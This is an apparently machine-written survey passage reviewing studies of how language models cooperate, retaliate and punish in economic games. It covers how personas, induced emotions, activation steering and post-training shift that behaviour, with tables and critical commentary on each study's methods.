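Gemini 3 Pro (2025) cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. We would expect this pattern if the threat of retaliation had kept it cooperating. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and 4.6 began at 99% to 100% and still cooperated in 56% to 57% of final rounds. The threat of retaliation can't explain those final choices if the models understood that the game was ending, but Affonso notes that they may not have applied this reasoning at all.

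The rest of Claude's decline in cooperation could reflect either retaliation or the approaching end of the game. Some of its opponents always defected and others defected often. If Claude always cooperated with faithful partners and retaliated against the rest, its average cooperation rate would fall over the game even if the approaching end made no difference to it. Checking whether it still cooperated on the last move with partners who had never defected would separate the two explanations.

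Models may defect in the last round partly because they remember the pattern from game theory textbooks, which discuss it at length. Bin Tareaf tested this in the prisoner's dilemma of SILICA, the set of experiments with twelve small open-weight models from 2023 to 2025. In one version, he changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more than defecting in every round, including the last. Of the ten models he could compare, three still defected in the last round. Defecting earned them less, so they seem to have repeated a familiar pattern.

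The models' explanations are not a reliable guide to why they defect either. In one of Affonso's example prompts, the game is at round 7 and the opponent has defected twice in a row against a cooperating player. Claude Opus 4.6 chose to forgive, explaining that "mutual cooperation benefits us both". GPT-5 Nano defected and cited the opponent's repeated defections, which sounds like retaliation. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, including the first, when there was nothing to retaliate against.

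### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

A model can also keep retaliating because it has misjudged its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) followed this process inside one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (2025). The model played 50 games against each of five fixed strategies. The prompt included up to ten previous rounds and gave the chance of the game continuing as 70%, although every game lasted 30 rounds.

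Tirapongprasert and colleagues split the model's written reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they interrupted the model and asked two multiple-choice questions: which strategy the opponent was using and what move to make. They read the answers from the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The table shows their results, converted into the probability of defecting, before any reasoning and after all of it. It leaves out grim trigger, against which the best move depends on whether the model has already defected.

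| Opponent | Best move | Defection before reasoning | Defection after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | defect | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | defect | 34% | 94% |
| Random | defect | 32% | 87% |
| Tit for tat | cooperate | 29% | 65% |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues emphasise that reasoning helps against most opponents but hurts against tit for tat, where the probability of the best move fell from 71% to 35%. The converted figures suggest a simpler account. Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation by about the same amount against every opponent. Reasoning then pushed it towards defection against all of them, and defection is the best move against three of the four. The model did distinguish between them somewhat, since it defected least against tit for tat.

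The model's errors against tit for tat grew over the game. When the model defected, tit for tat copied it. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly concluded that its opponent always defected. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ultimately misidentified its opponent, it had identified tit for tat earlier in the same reasoning.

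This is only partly a failure of reasoning, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, the record is the same for tit for tat and for an opponent that always defects. But the model could have tested the difference by cooperating. If the opponent is playing tit for tat, returning to steady cooperation earns 7 points on average over the remaining game, while continued defection earns 3.3. If the opponent always defects, two rounds of cooperation lose 1.7 points on average. The test is worthwhile if the chance of tit for tat is at least about a third. The model's average estimate of that chance in the last ten rounds was 43%, although it varied widely from game to game and was too low in many of them.

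In a game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues examined closely, the model considered tit for tat early in its reasoning in round 17, but soon turned to the idea that the opponent was trying to punish and exploit it, and defected. Each side's retaliation thus led to more retaliation. The same model could also exploit an opponent without provocation. Against one that always cooperated, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23.

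Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas about punishment that the model did not write down. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model is inclined to produce from its internal activations. In 71% of rounds, words such as "punish" and "retaliate" were among the top candidates but did not appear in the written reasoning. Such words were among the top candidates in 70% of reasoning segments against tit for tat, compared with 56% against an opponent that always defected.

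This is weak evidence of a hidden wish to punish. The words also appeared in 59% of segments when the opponent always cooperated and there was nothing to punish. The word list also doesn't distinguish punishing from being punished, so the activations could equally reflect fear of the opponent's retaliation. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether removing these ideas from the activations would change how the model plays, but they suggest this as a next step.

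### Small changes to the prompt

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 was just as unforgiving when they changed the order of the options, but order did affect some of the smaller models Bin Tareaf tested. Listing the two actions in the opposite order, with the same words and payoffs, cut cooperation from 85% of rounds to about 27% in Qwen3-14B (2025) and from 94% to about 54% in Llama 3.1 8B (2024). A preference for whichever option comes first would produce a shift like this if the usual prompt listed cooperation first.

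Changing only how the game was presented, such as showing the history as prose, usually had no clear effect. Bin Tareaf found significant differences in eight of 71 such comparisons across the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. Changes to what the prompt told the models or asked them to do mattered more often, in 56 of 111 comparisons. Two of the largest shifts were in Qwen3-8B (2025), which had cooperated in every round of the standard version. It stopped cooperating when given a self-interested persona, and its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points when it was told to think step by step before answering.

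The effect of step-by-step reasoning is in the same direction as what Tirapongprasert and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1-Distill and as the earlier public goods result for GPT-4o. But the effect isn't universal, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model in SILICA, still cooperated in 73% of rounds.

These changes in cooperation don't directly show whether the models became more retaliatory. In SILICA, each model played against a copy of itself. Five of the twelve models cooperated in every round of the standard version, so they never faced a defection to forgive or punish. Qwen3-4B never cooperated, so no opponent could exploit it. None of the twelve had an average cooperation rate between 20% and 50%, the range that Bin Tareaf takes from human studies.

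A model can therefore cooperate 100% of the time with its own copy whether it would forgive every defection or none. Scripted opponents like those used by Akata and colleagues can distinguish these cases, because every model then faces the same defection. Running that test with the options in both orders, with and without reasoning, would show whether a model's forgiveness is as sensitive to the prompt as its cooperation.

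## How personas, induced emotions and steering change punishment

Researchers deliberately change how a model plays in three main ways. A persona prompt assigns the model a role, such as a car salesman who always thinks of his own financial gain. An emotion prompt assigns it an emotion. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes as it processes the text, without changing the prompt. Researchers can also use steering to induce an emotion.

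### Agreeable and open-minded responders

In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) gave ultimatum responders different levels of agreeableness and openness, two of the "Big Five" personality traits. Each prompt listed adjectives linked to the trait or its opposite, with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely", to produce nine levels. Seven models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered offers out of $10, with 50 runs for each combination of level and offer.

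For each model and trait, the researchers fitted

$$y = \theta_t + \theta_o\,o + c,$$

where $y$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, $o$ is the offer as a share of the total, and $\theta_t$ is the effect of trait level $t$. More agreeable responders tended to accept more in all seven models. More open responders tended to reject more, again in all seven.

People who are more agreeable or more open are more likely to accept unfair offers, according to a 2007 doctoral dissertation by Pranjal Mehta that Zakazov and colleagues use as their benchmark. So the models matched people on agreeableness and did the opposite on openness. The benchmark is a single study of existing differences between people, none of whom were told to be "extremely" open, but that can't easily explain why the effect of openness reversed.

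The match on agreeableness may also be partly a coincidence. Zakazov and colleagues ran a second experiment based on Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. Agreeable people tend to give stronger shocks, perhaps because they go along with the experimenter, but the models' agreeable teachers stopped sooner. GPT-4o stopped at level 29 on average without a persona, at 34 as the least agreeable teacher and below 6 as the most agreeable. Agreeableness seems to have worked as a measure of how good or evil the character was. A kind character would accept a low offer and refuse to shock a stranger, which would explain why the models matched the human pattern in the first experiment and reversed it in the second.

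All the models answered personality questionnaires in line with their assigned traits. A researcher using only the questionnaires would have concluded that the personas worked, but would not have learned that an open persona makes a model more likely to reject offers.

Stronger wording did not always produce a stronger effect. Acceptance changed steadily with the trait level only in GPT-4. In the other models it sometimes reversed direction from one level to the next, so telling one of them to be "very agreeable" does not necessarily make it more lenient than telling it to be "agreeable".

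### Greedy, fair and selfless players

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned motives instead of traits, telling each proposer and responder to be greedy, fair or selfless. The models bargained over $10 in 2,700 games. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B (all 2024), and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (both 2025).

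Unlike in the usual ultimatum game, the proposer could make another offer after a rejection, for up to five rounds, and both players got nothing only if the fifth offer was also rejected. Rejecting one of the first four offers was therefore a bargaining move that cost nothing at the time. Only a rejection in the last round was certain to cost both players the money.

Costly rejections were rare even between two greedy players, who reached a deal in 93.7% of their games. Two fair players always reached one. Surprisingly, all three pairings with a selfless proposer failed more often than two greedy players did. Selfless responders may explain part of this, because Yadav and colleagues count rejecting a fair or favourable offer as consistent with selflessness. Such a rejection may signal that the proposer should keep more. A simple count of rejections would make a responder assigned a selfless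 persona look like a harsh punisher.

The agents usually chose strategies that suited their assigned motives. Greedy proposers opened with a strategy they labelled greedy in 896 of 899 games, and fair proposers opened with a fair one in 848 of 900. Selfless proposers were less consistent, opening with a generous strategy in 740 of 899. These figures come from an October 2026 revision, which corrected an analysis that had included some combinations of motive and strategy that no agent had chosen.

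Yadav and colleagues argue that greedy agents were less greedy than they should have been, because they expected a greedy proposer to claim at least 70% of the money and greedy proposers settled for 60% to 64% on average. The comparison is a little unfair because the 70% standard applies to opening proposals, while the lower figures are final shares, after any concessions. But greedy opening proposals also missed their target by more than fair ones did, so concessions don't fully explain the shortfall. The researchers suspect that training for cooperative behaviour makes the agents less greedy, but they had no models without such training to compare.

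The study also tested whether theory of mind, or reasoning about what someone believes, wants and intends, makes models act more like people. Some agents reasoned about their own mind, some about the other player's, and some about both. When proposing, agents that reasoned about the other player came closer to the expected shares than agents told to think step by step. But agents given no instruction to reason did almost as well, so the step-by-step agents seem to have been the exception. Reasoning about both minds had a clearer advantage when responders accepted offers. Most of these differences weakened when the researchers accounted for the dependence between games played under the same conditions, but the effects of the assigned motives largely remained.

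### Personas in a repeated game

A persona can affect retaliation only if the other player sometimes defects. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* by Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), a model with a persona talked to a partner and then chose to split or steal in each of 15 rounds. Splitting counted as cooperation and stealing as defection, and the payoffs matched the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. The partner was GPT-4.1 mini (2025), whose prompt gave it no strategy. All conversations were in European Portuguese.

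The researchers wrote 20 personas and gave them to four small open-weight models: Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B (2024 to 2026). One persona, Hugo, had a harsh upbringing and retaliates if betrayed. Another, Lúcia, still trusts people although her clients have cheated her. If personas controlled how the models played, Hugo and Lúcia should respond very differently to a partner who steals.

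The choice of model often mattered more than the persona. Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, whichever persona they had. The two Gemma models varied more. Personas that Leon and colleagues classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently, while the two "analytical" personas exploited their partner most.

These groups are a poor guide to retaliation. Hugo, who is vengeful, is in the same "reactive" group as Sofia, a shy student who avoids conflict no matter what, because both score high on neuroticism. An average for that group could hide opposite responses to betrayal. Each persona also played only eight sessions, one for each combination of model and temperature.

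Leon and colleagues define a retaliation rate, the share of the partner's steals that the agent answers by stealing in the next round, but they compare personas mainly on cooperation and exploitation. They also sort sessions into strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Their printed rule for grim trigger is too broad. It requires an agent to split first and, after some steal by the partner, to steal in every remaining round. If the partner steals in the last round, no rounds remain, so any agent that split first and stole at least once meets the condition. Some sessions could therefore be classified as grim trigger without any sustained retaliation.

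The dialogue contains some signs of retaliation. Gemma 3 12B, one of the four models that played the game, also labelled the messages by dividing each one's content among five topics. Talk of vengeance was more common when both players stole and less common when both split, and it rose when an agent felt exploited. When an agent stole from a partner who split, its messages were more often about money or practical circumstances. This pattern fits escalation after a betrayal, but the prompts also told agents to justify their decisions through the persona's life story. An agent playing Hugo would therefore be likely to mention revenge whether or not revenge was the reason for its move.

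Sakai and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Leon and colleagues, gave Big Five personalities to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agreeableness could lead all three models to cooperate, which raised concerns that others might exploit them. Together with the ultimatum results, this suggests that an agreeable persona makes models more lenient. A self-interested persona can be just as effective at reducing cooperation, and it ended Qwen3-8B's cooperation in Bin Tareaf's experiments.

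### Sad and disgusted responders

People who feel sad for reasons unrelated to the game reject more unfair ultimatum offers than people in a neutral mood, and disgust also raises rejections. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same moods affect language models. They induced the emotion before the offer and by unrelated means, whereas the models in the earlier experiment rated their feelings about an unfair split.

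They used two methods. The first was a prompt that told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and usually included examples of emotional writing. The second was a form of steering. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. From texts labelled by emotion, the researchers found a direction $v$ in this space that separates, say, sad writing from neutral writing. They then pushed the hidden state in that direction while the model generated its answer:

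$$\tilde h = h + \beta\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. The prompt and the model's stored weights stay the same.

Prompting and steering produced different written reasoning. In an example about choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, Qwen3-8B (2025) responded to a fear prompt by writing that the user wanted it to "pretend to be a human experiencing fear", and then worked out what a frightened person would choose. When the researchers steered it towards fear instead, it wrote that it was shaking. Tak and colleagues describe this as the difference between thinking about emotion and emotional thinking.

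For the ultimatum game, the researchers used 47 different offers, covering every whole-dollar offer below half of totals from $5 to $15. They tested two sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, two sizes of Llama 3.1 (2024), and the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B (2025). Sadness and disgust raised rejection rates in most of these models. The exception was Olmo 3 Instruct, whose shifts were weaker or in the wrong direction. That model may have been bad at the tasks rather than unaffected by emotion, since its choices in a test with gambles mostly followed the order of the options.

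The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. Tak and colleagues report it as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. This puts ultimatum rejections on the same scale as gambling choices and moral judgments, but it doesn't show how many more offers a sad model refuses. For yes-or-no decisions, a rise in rejections from 0% to 5% and a rise from 40% to 56% both give a $g$ of about 0.32.

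Tak and colleagues suggest that this result was so consistent because the ultimatum game is among the most studied experiments in economics, and the effects of emotion on it probably appear in the models' training data. A model told to be sad could then reject more offers because sad people do so in its training data. The dictator game results support this idea a little. Sadness made models with thinking switched on give more, as it does in people, but its effect on models without thinking was less consistent. A general change in preferences would not clearly explain why emotion has a more reliable effect in the better-known game.

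Steering seems less open to this objection because the prompt doesn't mention an emotion. But steering towards sadness can still activate whatever the model has learned about sad people, including how they play economic games. Steering can also damage the model's grasp of the task. In the fear example, $\beta$ was 100, the top of the range the researchers chose for Qwen3-8B, and the model's output lost track of the question and turned to which option was worse. Such confusion might increase rejections without any emotional cause. To check this, one would need to see whether the extra rejections fell mainly on the worst offers, as they should if the model is reacting to unfairness.

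When sadness was induced, models with thinking switched on gave away more as dictators, and most models rejected more offers as responders. Even taken at face value, these results don't suggest spite, since a spiteful player would reject offers but give nothing away. A sad model could both give more and reject more if it put less weight on its own payoff.

### Moving the acceptance threshold from inside

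*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* compares prompts and steering in one model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (2024), with offers from 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. It uses two kinds of steering. One relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active "features", which another model has labelled with readable descriptions. The researchers found a feature labelled as relating to altruism, increased its activation, and converted the result back into a hidden state, from which Llama continued.

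The other kind uses a probe, a simple classifier that tells two types of hidden state apart. The researchers recorded Llama's hidden states as it answered many offers, labelled acceptances "high altruism" and rejections "low altruism", and trained the probe to distinguish them. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden state, as in the formula above, and adjusted the strength to aim for a chosen acceptance threshold.

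| How researchers obtained the decision | Lowest share Llama 3.3 70B accepted |
|---|---|
| Asked for its minimum (Araujo and Uhlig's average) | 10% |
| Made offers, with no persona | just above 30% |
| Made offers, with an altruistic persona | 10%, the lowest offer tested |
| Showed examples of reasoned decisions first | about 10% to 40%, depending on the examples |
| Steered with the probe | targets of 30% to 60% |

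Prompts were therefore a serious alternative to steering in this game. The examples were invented ultimatum decisions with written reasons, and changing how many of them ended in acceptance moved the threshold gradually. Steering had a clearer advantage in a gambling task, where the same kind of examples hardly changed the model's choices. Persona prompts were also hard to adjust in that task, because telling the model to be "barely" risk-taking had no effect, while "slightly" made it gamble at very poor odds.

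The labels may be misleading, because accepting a low offer isn't necessarily altruistic. Llama with an altruistic persona behaves exactly as a selfish player would. The experiment shows that researchers can make the model more or less willing to reject offers, but not which motive they changed.

The probe may have detected the size of the offer rather than a motive. Llama's decision depended mainly on offer size, so most of the hidden states labelled "low altruism" came from trials with low offers. Steering the model along the probe's direction might therefore make it treat an offer of 40 like an offer of 20, without changing its standard of fairness. Training the probe only on offers close to the threshold, where the model accepts some and rejects others of the same size, would help rule this out.

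The highest target thresholds are also hard to attribute to a concern for fairness. A responder with a threshold of 60% rejects an equal split and leaves both players with nothing. Envy can't explain this, since even an extremely envious player accepts half. Spite could explain it in a person, but in a steered model a simpler explanation is that the researchers pushed it towards "reject" until it rejected fair offers too. The effect levelled off at extreme steering strengths, so the model may not have reached every target.

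The autoencoder shows roughly what the model represents while it decides. Without steering, the most active features concerned payoffs in social situations, cooperation and competition, and the language of offers. A feature for "experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies" was also active, though less so. Llama therefore seems to recognise the prompt as an experiment, which it would need to do to recall the experiment's published results, but this doesn't prove that it recalls them.

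The list of active features changed little when the model was given the altruistic persona, and the altruism feature did not rise to the top. It rose to the top only when the researchers increased it directly. So a prompt and an internal change aimed at the same trait can work in different ways, even if both make the model accept lower offers.

### Whether a model has a disposition of its own

Across the six models that Araujo and Uhlig compared, average rejection thresholds ranged from 0.2% to 47% of the sum. Changing only the instructions and examples moved Llama 3.3 70B's threshold between about 10% and 40%, most of that range. A statement such as "Llama rejects offers below 30%" is therefore incomplete without the prompt, because it describes how the model behaves under that prompt more than it describes a stable trait.

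Behaviour without a persona still matters because many users never assign one. But a prompt without a persona isn't neutral, because the model still has to infer a role from the wording. That inference can matter a lot. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, Mistral Small 3.1 was far more generous as "Player A" than as an adviser.

Resistance to instructions may be better evidence of a disposition than any single threshold. Phi-4 and Ministral mostly kept splitting even when given suspicious, selfish or vengeful personas, whereas the Gemma models varied more. A cooperative tendency that survives an instruction to be selfish is more the model's own than one that disappears when the prompt changes. By that standard, small models with a fixed habit would seem to have the firmest characters, which is a reason not to read much moral significance into this resistance. A model may also ignore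 its persona because it follows long prompts poorly.

Researchers could separate a firm preference from a failure to follow instructions by giving the same model several personas and a partner who defects at fixed points. A model that understands the vengeful persona, Hugo, but still forgives should be able to predict that Hugo would retaliate. If it can't, its forgiveness is weak evidence of what it prefers.

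## What instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change

Personas, emotion prompts and steering change how a finished model plays. Post-training happens earlier and may also create or remove a tendency to punish. Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data. Teo's comparison of six Qwen 2.5 models can't isolate it either, because all six were already instruction-tuned.

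A better method is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive stages of training. Some developers of open-weight models publish them. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. After that, developers usually train it to give answers that people prefer, or use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. If two checkpoints consistently play differently, the training between them is the likely cause. But a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it may play differently because the rules affect its choices less, not because it has different preferences about the outcome.

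### Seven models at three stages

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du et al., 2026), by a different team from *Outraged AI*, compared seven small open-weight models at three stages: base, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning ("aligned"). Copies of the same checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in each of seven games, including a public goods game and a three-player prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round.

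No game had a separate punishment option, so a player could retaliate only by ceasing to cooperate. In the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, stopping also earns the player more in the current round. In some of the other games, it can be costly. For example, when a joint project needs all three players, one who opts out while the others join gives up part of its payoff and leaves them with nothing. But a player might also opt out because it doubts that the others will join. The published cooperation rates don't separate these two motives, so they don't measure costly punishment.

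In one version the prompt showed the last two rounds, and in another the last forty. Liu and colleagues use "memory curse" for a fall in cooperation when models can see more past rounds. If $p_s(L)$ is the cooperation rate at training stage $s$ with $L$ rounds visible, the effect of the longer history is

$$H_s = p_s(40) - p_s(2),$$

and a negative value indicates a memory curse. The table gives this effect in percentage points, averaged over the six games with two choices. The last two columns show how often models contributed in the public goods game when they saw forty rounds and each contributed token returned 0.4 to its owner.

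| Base model and later versions | Effect, base | Effect, supervised | Effect, aligned | Contributed, base | Contributed, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B (2025) | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 | 5% | 9% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B (2024) | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 | 100% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B (2024) | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 | 99% | 3% |
| InternLM2 7B (2024) | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B / Nemotron-Cascade (2025) | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 | 13% | 29% |
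| Llama 3.1 8B / Tülu 3 (2024) | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 | 98% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B / Zephyr (2023) | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 | 48% | 84% |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 | 57% | 31% |

The longer history reduced cooperation in every supervised and aligned model, and in six of the seven lineages the drop was larger than in the base model. Most of this extra decline was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Its size is uncertain because there are only seven lineages. Based on the published spread, the 95% interval for the extra decline at the supervised stage is about 0.2 to 13.7 points.

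Three of the base models contributed in at least 98% of rounds, so they could not have reacted much to history, whether the prompt showed two rounds or forty. Excluding those three lineages reduces the average extra decline in the aligned models from 9.8 points to 6.3, and in one of the remaining four lineages the aligned model declines less than its base model. Post-training therefore probably strengthens the reaction to history, but part of the measured effect comes from lineages whose base models barely responded to the game.

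Those base models probably did not prefer to cooperate. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action more than 99% of the time in five games. But in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each claim an amount and their combined payoff is highest when both claim the maximum, its average claim was only about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A tendency to pick the first option would explain both results if the prompt listed the cooperative action first in the five games and the lowest claim first in the traveller's dilemma.

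The same three models account for the entire fall in average contributions in the last two columns. In the other four lineages, the aligned model contributed more than its base model, but three of those four aligned models cooperated less than their base models in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether defections cause the decline

A checkpoint with a larger memory curse does not necessarily react more strongly to a partner's defections. Each model played against copies of itself, so a checkpoint that defected more also had more defections in its history. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which one player stops cooperating after a defection, its partner stops in response, and neither readily resumes. They did not measure how strongly each checkpoint reacted to a single defection.

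They also wrote seven artificial records to compare checkpoints on identical histories. In one, only the model had cooperated. In another, everyone had cooperated for 20 rounds and then all the partners had stopped. Comparing these records with ones where the partners kept cooperating would measure the response to betrayal at each training stage. The published results don't allow this comparison because they average all the records together.

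Another test used records from real public goods games and included only supervised and aligned checkpoints. The prompt either showed or hid the record, and described the current round as either the last or very likely to be followed by another.

| What the prompt said about the future | Effect of showing the record, supervised | Effect of showing the record, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of another round | −16 points | −22 points |
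| This is the last round | −16 points | −12 points |

A selfish player would contribute nothing in the last round, regardless of what the record showed. The models contributed less after seeing the record, which is consistent with either retaliation for its own sake or a habit of matching what others gave. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which could have affected contributions too. The last-round effects varied widely between lineages, with standard deviations of 22 and 32 points, larger than the averages.

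The aligned models also reacted less than the supervised ones in the last round, so this test provides no evidence that preference training makes models more inclined to take revenge. Post-training seems to make cooperation more fragile when models see a long history, but whether it makes them less forgiving of a particular defection remains unknown.

### Different kinds of reinforcement learning

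Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron-Cascade model through four more stages. The table shows results for five games. The first column is again based on forty visible rounds.

| Training completed | Cooperation | Effect of the longer history |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 46% | −7.8 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | −9.8 |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 39% | −19.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 53% | −11.4 |
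| Reinforcement learning on maths | 54% | −11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 53% | −7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on software repair | 52% | −10.1 |

The effects of reinforcement learning varied. In the first lineage, training on human preferences lowered cooperation and doubled the effect of history, while training on instructions reversed much of that. Maths training changed very little in that lineage, but in DeepSeekMath, reinforcement learning on maths cut public goods contributions from 35% to 3%. The one-shot games and the games with optional sanctions raised the possibility that training models to reason makes them more selfish, but these two lineages suggest that the result depends on the model and on what it learned beforehand.

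Single-decision tests can also misrepresent the effects of training. In the public goods game, aligned models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than supervised ones when making a single choice, but 0.8 points less often over 200 rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, the aligned models' advantage shrank or their disadvantage grew in all seven lineages when the game was repeated.

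### Cooperation before any instruction tuning

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found evidence in Llama 3 8B (2024) against the common explanation that language models cooperate because of alignment training. Yadav and colleagues, for instance, suspected that this training held back their greedy bargainers.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens, which converts a model's hidden state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In a prisoner's dilemma, this estimates how strongly the model favours "Cooperate" or "Defect" at each layer. The instruction-tuned model favoured defection for about three quarters of its layers, then its probability of cooperating rose to 95% before falling to 39% at the final layer. The base model's probability of cooperating reached about 99%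 and stayed there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency exists before instruction tuning, and that instruction tuning restrains it. They suggest that the model learned the tendency from human writing, but they did not test this.

The instruction-tuned model's prompts contained 5 to 24 rounds of mutual defection. If the base model was given similar histories, it readily cooperated after long mutual defection, and instruction tuning made it much less likely to do so. That would fit the stronger effect of history in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

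However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and the base model's result comes from an older procedure. With that procedure, the instruction-tuned model's peak was about 80% instead of 95%. A difference of that size couldn't explain the whole gap between the two models' final answers, but it makes the exact figures unreliable.

The tendency may also have little to do with helpfulness. Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B (all 2024 and instruction-tuned) cooperated in every round against copies of themselves. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" seem to have caused much of the cooperation. No one tried neutral names on the base model, so its 99% cooperation rate could reflect a bias toward the word "Cooperate".

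The three larger models rarely cooperated with the small instruction-tuned Llama, which nearly always defected. Judging from the published distances from mutual defection, each cooperated in at most about three of 50 rounds on average, so they evidently stopped cooperating soon after meeting a defector. But defecting also raised their payoff, and without their base versions for comparison, the result can't show whether training taught them to retaliate.

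The two studies weaken the claim that cooperation comes from alignment training, at least in small models. They also don't support the claim that training generally makes models selfish, since Zephyr's contributions rose from 48% to 84%. Neither study tested a large base model.

### Predicting when people refuse

Post-training may also affect how well a model predicts human retaliation. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) gave 120 pairs of base and aligned models the record of a game up to a human decision and measured the probability each model assigned to each possible choice. They then correlated these probabilities with 10,050 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated matrix games.

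The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining games. In these games, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round, and the human accepted or rejected the offer. Both got nothing if they did not agree by the deadline. Rejecting an offer before the deadline was partly a bid for a better one, so even these decisions do not cleanly measure costly punishment.

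Base models still predicted better about five times as often as aligned models when both received identical prompts, so the prompt format doesn't explain the gap. Aligned models predicted better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in the first round of longer games, but they lost that advantage as the history grew.

Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment teaches models to expect behaviour that people approve of, while people in long games bluff, reciprocate and retaliate. That is plausible, but they scored whole sets of decisions without isolating retaliation. They also measured correlation, which a constant error doesn't affect. A model that overestimated every acceptance probability by ten percentage points could still have a perfect correlation, so the results don't establish that aligned models expect people to accept too many unfair offers.

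Base models predict how people react to earlier moves well, even though several of the base models Liu and colleagues tested barely reacted to them in play. These findings are compatible. A model that gives cooperation a 97% probability after a betrayal and 99% otherwise will cooperate almost constantly, but that small difference can still help it predict which people will defect. A model can also predict how people retaliate without retaliating itself.

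### Rejecting an offer that leaves 15 points

A model that becomes more cooperative through training could become either more or less willing to pay for punishment. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-4o almost always cooperated, but whether it punished a cheat depended on whether it was the observer or the victim.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) measured rejections in which the responder gave up points. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on splits of 100 points, and both players received 10 if the responder rejected the split.

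| Split (proposer / responder) | GPT-4o accepted | People accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 100% | 96% |
| 75 / 25 | 100% | 90% |
| 80 / 20 | 96% | 88% |
| 85 / 15 | 54% | 81% |
| Average of all six splits tested | 92% | 91% |

The averages are almost equal, but they hide a large difference at the most unequal split, where GPT-4o rejected far more often than people did. This seems to conflict with the minimum of $1 out of $100 that GPT-4o gave Wang and colleagues. Here, though, rejecting 15 points cost only 5 and took 75 from the proposer. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a responder accepts if

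$$15 - 70\alpha \ge 10, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \alpha \le 0.07.$$

GPT-4o accepted about half the time, which suggests an envy parameter near 0.07. In an ordinary ultimatum game, a model with that parameter would reject only offers below about 6% of the total. The low cost of punishment therefore explains much of the apparent severity. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini (both 2025) hardly cooperated in the other roles but still accepted offers.

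### Training towards chosen preferences

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on decisions that they had calculated from two utility functions. One version maximised its own payoff. The other also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, \hat y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x).$$

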